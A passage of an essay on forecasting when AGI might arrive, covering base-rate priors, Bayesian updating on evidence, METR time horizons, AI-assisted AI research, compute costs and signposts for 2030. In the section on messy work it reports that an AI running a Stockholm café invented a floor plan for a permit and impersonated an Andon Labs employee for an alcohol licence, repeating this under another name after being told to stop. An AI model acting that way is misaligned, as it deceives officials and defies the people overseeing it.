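| 1 in 300 | 11% | 10% | 10% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 93% |

The estimate depends far more on the starting assumption than on the seventy years of failure. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI within a 40-year career was about 12 per cent in 1956 and is about 10 per cent now. Someone who began with that assumption already expected a long wait, so seventy years without AGI gave them little reason to change their estimate. The failures greatly lower the estimate only for people who began with a chance as high as the one Laplace's rule gives.

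The same is true of the idea that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave this idea a 10 per cent chance of being true, and otherwise used the 1 in 300 rule. Seventy years of failure would raise that chance only to about 12 per cent. A sceptic who thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving by 2066 must have other reasons, such as a belief that it was always likely to take many centuries, or evidence about what present methods can't do.

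A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson admits that the trials aren't literally real, but argues that other models give similar answers if the inputs are similar. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but the inputs are still just as subjective. The method also ignores how close researchers already are to AGI, which Davidson says many people would consider the most important evidence.

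### Counting work instead of years

Giving every year equal weight may be a mistake, since far more people worked on AI in 2025 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the total amount of AI research done to date as a trial. He took 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth of American research, as the normal rate. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, so each year of AI research counted as roughly two and a half ordinary years. This raised his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4 per cent to 8 per cent.

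For the 40 years from 2026, the same method gives about 17 per cent if AI research keeps growing by 11 per cent a year, and about 13 per cent if growth drops to 4 per cent after 2036, as Davidson assumed in his longer forecasts. Counting plain years gave 10 per cent.

He got a higher figure, 15 per cent by 2036, by counting increases in the computation used to train the largest AI system. The figure was higher partly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date, around when computers comparable to a brain became affordable. In his cautious scenario, the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

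In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation it might need, partly by comparison with the brain, and how soon developers would have it. Her central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why that now looks late to many forecasters. She expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently programs use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, mostly because researchers improved their methods much faster than she had assumed. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

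The early optimists predicted dates that were too early, but her mistake shows that a careful forecast can also predict too late a date. It doesn't establish that forecasts of earlier dates are right, since nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, or whether computation is all that is missing.

Counting trials by computation instead of calendar years also changes the estimate of when AGI is most likely to arrive. The computation available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, not counting better methods. Forty years at that rate would multiply it by about 10²², which no budget could cover, so growth has to slow down. Most of the trials would therefore come early in the 40-year career of a researcher who starts in 2026, whereas counting calendar years spreads the chance almost evenly until 2066.

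## What evidence would justify expecting or doubting AGI within a career

A base rate takes no account of what AI systems can do. Using evidence about their capabilities requires comparing how likely an observation would be if AGI arrives by 2066 with how likely it would be if AGI doesn't. The more the first probability exceeds the second, the more strongly the observation supports AGI within a career. If the two are about equal, even an impressive or embarrassing observation shouldn't change the estimate.

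### A worked example

Suppose someone gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2066. All the percentages in this example are illustrative.

| Observation | Chance if AGI comes by 2066 | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 an AI has run a small shop at a profit for a year | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| No AI has done so by 2030 | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| The best model of 2027 still invents facts | 95% | 98% | 49% |

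An AI running a shop at a profit by 2030 is three times as likely if AGI will arrive within a career as if it won't. If the chance of AGI in that time starts at 50 per cent, seeing such a shop would raise it to 75 per cent, and reaching 2030 without one would lower it to about 33 per cent. AI systems still making up facts in 2027 would hardly change the estimate, because almost everyone expects them to.

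Anyone who would raise their estimate after a success has to lower it after a failure. In this example the shop has a 40 per cent chance of success overall. The estimate would be 75 per cent after a success and 33 per cent after a failure, and weighting these by their chances gives about 50 per cent, the starting estimate. A sceptic who counts every failed test as confirmation and dismisses every passed one as a trick breaks this rule, as does an optimist who does the reverse.

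Most real observations deserve a smaller ratio than three to one. AI would probably make a lot of progress before 2030 even if AGI didn't come until 2070, so that progress would be only weak evidence that AGI will come by 2066. Observations with a common cause also shouldn't be counted separately. Three coding tests at three to one each would raise the estimate from 50 to 96 per cent, but if all three scores rose because developers trained their models more on code, together they should count for little more than one test.

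### Will there be a warning sign that everyone accepts?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that nothing short of AGI itself would persuade everyone that it was close. He started from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. A student alone responded to the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm gets people out mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such shared signal for AGI, only ambiguous signs whose meaning people could always dispute.

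Yudkowsky noted that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. A technology arrives when the best-informed group can build it, but most experts estimate how far off it is from what they know and how hard the work is with their present tools. According to Yudkowsky, "fifty years away" often means that the speaker doesn't see how to do it, and people feel this way both fifty years and two years before the technology arrives.

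Yudkowsky chose both cases because the forecasts failed. Fermi's was also less bad than it sounds, since he allowed a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and about one in ten such estimates should be. The cases are a good reason to give little weight to an expert's confident denial but, as Yudkowsky accepted, not to think AGI is near, because people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

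One reader of the essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, and that estimate is correct even just before the 1 comes up. AI research is only partly like this, because researchers can see some of the progress they make.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90 per cent on sentences like Winograd's parade permit. Programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent on such sentences, and within months a new method scored up to 70 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that confident forecasts of a long wait did not come from any real model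 of progress. That was a fair criticism of the panel, but Brooks and Marcus have since published the kind of dated predictions he asked for.

Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky described. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which the participant surrounded by actors stayed put while an alarm rang. She thought people usually respond to danger as evidence builds up, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. This process is slower than it should be because people hide their fear in company, but each person can allow for that bias and decide how much evidence is enough.

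Events since 2017 support parts of both arguments. Yudkowsky wrote that some sceptical scientists would believe AGI was imminent once an AI seemed smart in conversation, and he treated such an AI as already being AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart to many people in 2022 but was not AGI. Researchers kept disagreeing, as he had expected, but the AI Impacts survey date moved twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023. This looks more like the gradual process Grace described. A researcher deciding what to expect should therefore look for many observations with modest likelihood ratios rather than wait for a decisive one.

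The method a system uses also affects how much its success means. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first impressive tasks AI masters are usually the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that a program could play excellent chess without any general method. He gave more weight to AlphaGo because its designers had applied fairly general learning techniques to Go.

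### What changed Douglas Hofstadter's mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Kim in a June 2023 podcast interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, that he had expected it to take hundreds of years before anything came close to a human mind. He learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he thought of AI as the attempt to make rigid machines behave fluidly.

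That is Hofstadter's later recollection. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes him as preferring a world where computers are "still very very stupid", which is a preference rather than a forecast. The remark probably comes from Cohen's *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following 'I am a Strange Loop'* (2008), which dates the conversation to September 2007. He clearly changed his mind, but the evidence for how much rests partly on his memory.

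When asked in 2023 how soon machines would surpass people, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea. Those estimates point to 2028 and 2043, both within the career of someone starting in 2026. He told Kim that a series of results had changed his view: Deep Blue, programs that beat the best Go players, better translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and poetry. He was also surprised that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could do so much.

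Hofstadter's change of mind was more gradual than the interview suggests. In Quartz's *Q&A*, he was already wondering after AlphaGo whether machines would surpass the human level rather than level off below it. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, he had privately expressed similar worries since at least 2014, although he energetically criticised the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public.

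Hofstadter had expected a long wait because he thought computers were rigid, so fluent language from a program was strong evidence against that reason. It should have changed his forecast more than the forecast of someone who had always thought a program could learn fluency from enough text. The distress he described at length is not additional evidence.

In an update to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), Hofstadter called it a deep mistake to treat systems like ChatGPT as dependable authorities about the world. He mentioned a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4.

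### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of progress towards machines that can work alone. To calculate one, METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take skilled people longer, and reads off the task length at which the rate is 50 per cent.

| Model | Date | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
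| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. The GPT-5 figure comes from an earlier table, so it may be slightly high. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable, because its set has too few tasks that long. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reviewed this and other evidence in July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (Wiblin, 2026). He puts the doubling time at seven months until the middle of 2024 and four months since.

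Going from tasks that take 16 hours to tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, requires about seven doublings. Models would get there in the middle of 2028 if each doubling took four months, and by about 2040 even if each took two years. For a forecast that runs to 2066, the exact speed of the trend therefore matters less than whether success on METR's tasks carries over to other work.

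Wiblin gives good reasons to doubt that progress on these tasks extends to other work. The tasks are mostly well-specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. A computer can check many of the answers, and developers have strong commercial reasons to concentrate their training on these areas. Progress there may be weak evidence of progress on work where nobody learns for months whether a decision was right.

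His other objections make less difference over a career. The people METR times are new to the software they work on, and someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, the horizons would be ten times too long, but at the present pace models would make up the difference in about thirteen months.

The 50 per cent success rate is also far below what an employer would accept. By METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes. At 80 per cent success, the horizon METR gave for Mythos was just over three hours, less than a fifth of the 50 per cent figure. Closing that gap would take a little over two doublings, so requiring 80 per cent success also delays the date by months or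 a few years if the trend continues.

### AI that does AI research

If AI could do most AI research, progress might speed up so much that past rates would no longer be a useful guide. Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of its own work. According to Wiblin, the company reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company adopted, that each member of staff was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, and that Claude succeeded at about 75 per cent of difficult open-ended programming tasks, up from 10 per cent nine months before. In September Anthropic added that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

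Programming is only part of research. Suppose that it takes up 40 per cent of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 60 per cent remains, so the team works 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. AI could double the team's speed this way only if programming took up at least half its time.

Choosing what to work on matters too, but Anthropic's evidence about this is weaker. When its researchers believed they had taken a wrong direction, Mythos suggested a better one 64 per cent of the time. This is an easier test, because it includes only choices the researchers already considered mistakes. When they thought they had chosen well, AI had a better idea only 20 per cent of the time. AI systems also judged which direction was better, though they could see how each had turned out.

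In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the process by giving AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and both models are older than Astra, but the results fit the pattern in Anthropic's figures, where AI does better at carrying out research than at deciding what it means.

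The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The model tried different approaches until one worked, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin reports that mathematicians were impressed, but that few had been trying to disprove the conjecture, because they thought it was true. All the ideas the model needed were already published, but combining known ideas from distant fields is a large part of what human researchers do.

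If AI were already transforming AI research, progress should be speeding up. Epoch AI combines scores from about 40 tests into a single index of AI capabilities. It estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step. Since then the pace has been steady, at about 14 or 15 points a year.

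Anthropic seemed to see a jump in its own version of the index, where Mythos made about six months' progress in three months. But progress returned to the old rate over the next two months, even though staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin thinks the jump came mostly from the model's size, which is rumoured to be five times that of Anthropic's previous largest models. Two measurements taken two months apart are not enough to settle the question.

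Automated researchers would also be short of computers to run experiments on. Anthropic's staff has grown from tens to thousands without a radical speedup. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of his PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that the remaining problems were harder, so the field as a whole had not moved hundreds of times faster. Automation could still have a larger effect than hiring did, since AI systems may find ways to get more out of the same computers. The evidence so far shows that AI helps a great deal with AI research, but not that it has made progress accelerate continuously.

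### Can computing keep growing?

The world's supply of computing power for AI has been roughly tripling every year. Wiblin estimates that the industry will spend about $600 billion on it in 2026. He calculates that the new data centres would need to bring in about the same amount in revenue each year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course to reach an annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by December.

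That growth can't last long. Over the past decade, the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 30 per cent a year. Even if that continues, spending must grow 2.1-fold a year for computing to triple annually. Starting from $600 billion, spending would reach about $11.7 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of everything the world now produces in a year. But the price has recently risen. By July 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, cost 50 per cent more than in December. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only about 20 per cent a year, so manufacturers can't make as many chips as customers want.

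A slowdown in the growth of computing would be good evidence against AGI in the early 2030s, particularly for anyone who attributes past progress to more computing. It would be much weaker evidence against AGI by 2066. If computing tripled every year until 2030 and then grew by only 30 per cent a year, it would still increase more than ten-thousandfold between 2030 and 2066. Better methods would add to that, though research funding might shrink if investors lost confidence.

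Revenue is weak evidence about AGI. Anthropic's was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, after growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate it would exceed the output of the world economy early in 2028, so the growth will have to slow. The sales show that AI is useful, but AI that does parts of many jobs but no whole job could also sell very well, possibly for decades.

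### Messy work, memory and learning on the job

The strongest evidence for a long wait is that AI still does poorly on work without clear instructions or quick feedback. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of self-contained tasks from 44 professions, graders prefer the human professional's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5 per cent of the time, although the graders are AI systems. But on AA-Briefcase, which gives a model thousands of disorganised files and about a month's worth of work, Fable completes every part of a task only about 3 per cent of the time.

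Results from simulated business are similar. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Wiblin says models finished with about $1,000 a year ago and now finish with about $10,000, but that the designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The comparison is imperfect because some newer models earn less after their developers trained them to behave more ethically, and because the best strategy in the simulation is rather strange.

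Andon Labs has put AI systems in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. People make the coffee, while the AI hires staff, orders supplies and deals with officials. In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of food and drink, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The AI invented a floor plan for an application to put tables outside. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and did so again under another name after being told to stop. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months, mostly because of rent. Many new businesses run by people also lose money, so the losses are weaker evidence of the systems' abilities than their mistakes and lack of any long-term strategy.

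Planned Obsolescence offers a more hopeful comparison, because the blog published its predictions in January 2026 and scored them in August. The blog gave AI an 80 per cent chance of playing a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In June, Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. The blog also gave AI an 80 per cent chance of being able to organise a children's party for about 20 guests, but it was unclear in August whether AI could do this. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far out of reach. Overall, milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted, though tasks that are easy to describe in advance tend to be easier for AI.

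Nobody has a good measure of whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions, and the answer matters more for predicting when AGI will arrive than any current score. If AI is improving half as fast at messy work as at programming, AGI may come only a few years later than the time horizons suggest. If messy work depends on an ability that present training doesn't improve, AGI could be decades away. Today's failures are strong evidence that AGI won't arrive next year but much weaker evidence that it won't arrive by 2066, since a 2026 model might fail in these ways whether or not AGI arrives by then.

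Learning on the job, which Schank thought essential, may be such an ability. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, named it in April 2026 as one of the problems researchers still have to solve, along with memory, consistency and reasoning. Preserving Astra's earlier reasoning was enough to raise its ARC-AGI-3 score enormously, but becoming a better manager over a year requires much more than remembering the rules of a game for an hour.

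Physical skill remains further behind, as Brooks expected, but that matters mainly for HLMI.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

Forecasters have recently moved their predicted dates for AGI both earlier and later. At the end of 2025, many expected AGI later than they had a year before. Wiblin recalls that training models to reason had not improved their other abilities as much as people hoped, that agents were too unreliable to use, and that GPT-5 had disappointed the public. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher, called agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work.

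Two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy wrote that "some powerful alien tool was handed around". Tens of thousands of programmers had a similar experience with Claude Opus 4.5. His remark counts against his forecast about agents, at least for code, but he was describing changes in programming and gave no new date for AGI.

Epoch AI's index had not slowed during the months of pessimism, so people were probably overreacting to a few products. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or world models that would explain the improvement in agents. He thinks developers simply used more data and computing, until models made few enough mistakes at each step to finish a long job. Sceptics had said agents would not work without those missing abilities. Agents improved anyway, though the abilities may still be necessary for AGI.

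Hassabis's forecast for AGI has moved steadily earlier. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or sooner. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that by October he was saying two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, and attributes part of his growing confidence to agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

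Like other leaders of AI companies, Hassabis knows about unreleased systems but also has something to sell. Tom's Guide reports that he admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said of his estimate. Someone who can foresee that their estimate will keep moving in one direction should revise it now, so either progress keeps surprising him or his earlier dates were too cautious. His new estimate has the advantage that anyone can check it by the end of 2029.

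### What to look for by 2030

If AGI has not arrived by 2030, these observations should lengthen expectations:

- Epoch AI's index rises by less than 7 points a year for two years in a row, half its recent rate, while computing for AI is still at least doubling every year. A slowdown in both would be less worrying for optimists, because the lack of computing could explain it.
- On a new set of tasks that includes month-long projects, the time horizon at 80 per cent success takes more than two years to double.
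- The best models still complete fewer than one in five of the tasks in AA-Briefcase, or in a similar test that developers have not trained for.
- AI systems lead most of the research at a major laboratory for two years, by the laboratory's own measure, and the index rises no faster than before.

These should shorten them:

- An AI runs an ordinary shop or café at a profit for a full year. People do the physical work, but nobody steps in to correct its decisions.
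- An AI plans a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, including the budget, the suppliers and the seating, and does it for several couples in a row.
- An AI system starts a job it wasn't trained for and, after six months, has improved about as much as a new employee would, without its developer retraining it.
- In a larger version of the test by Kirgis and colleagues, with at least 20 unpublished questions, the original researchers accept most of the AI's results.
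- Epoch AI's index rises by more than 28 points a year for two years in a row, twice its recent rate.
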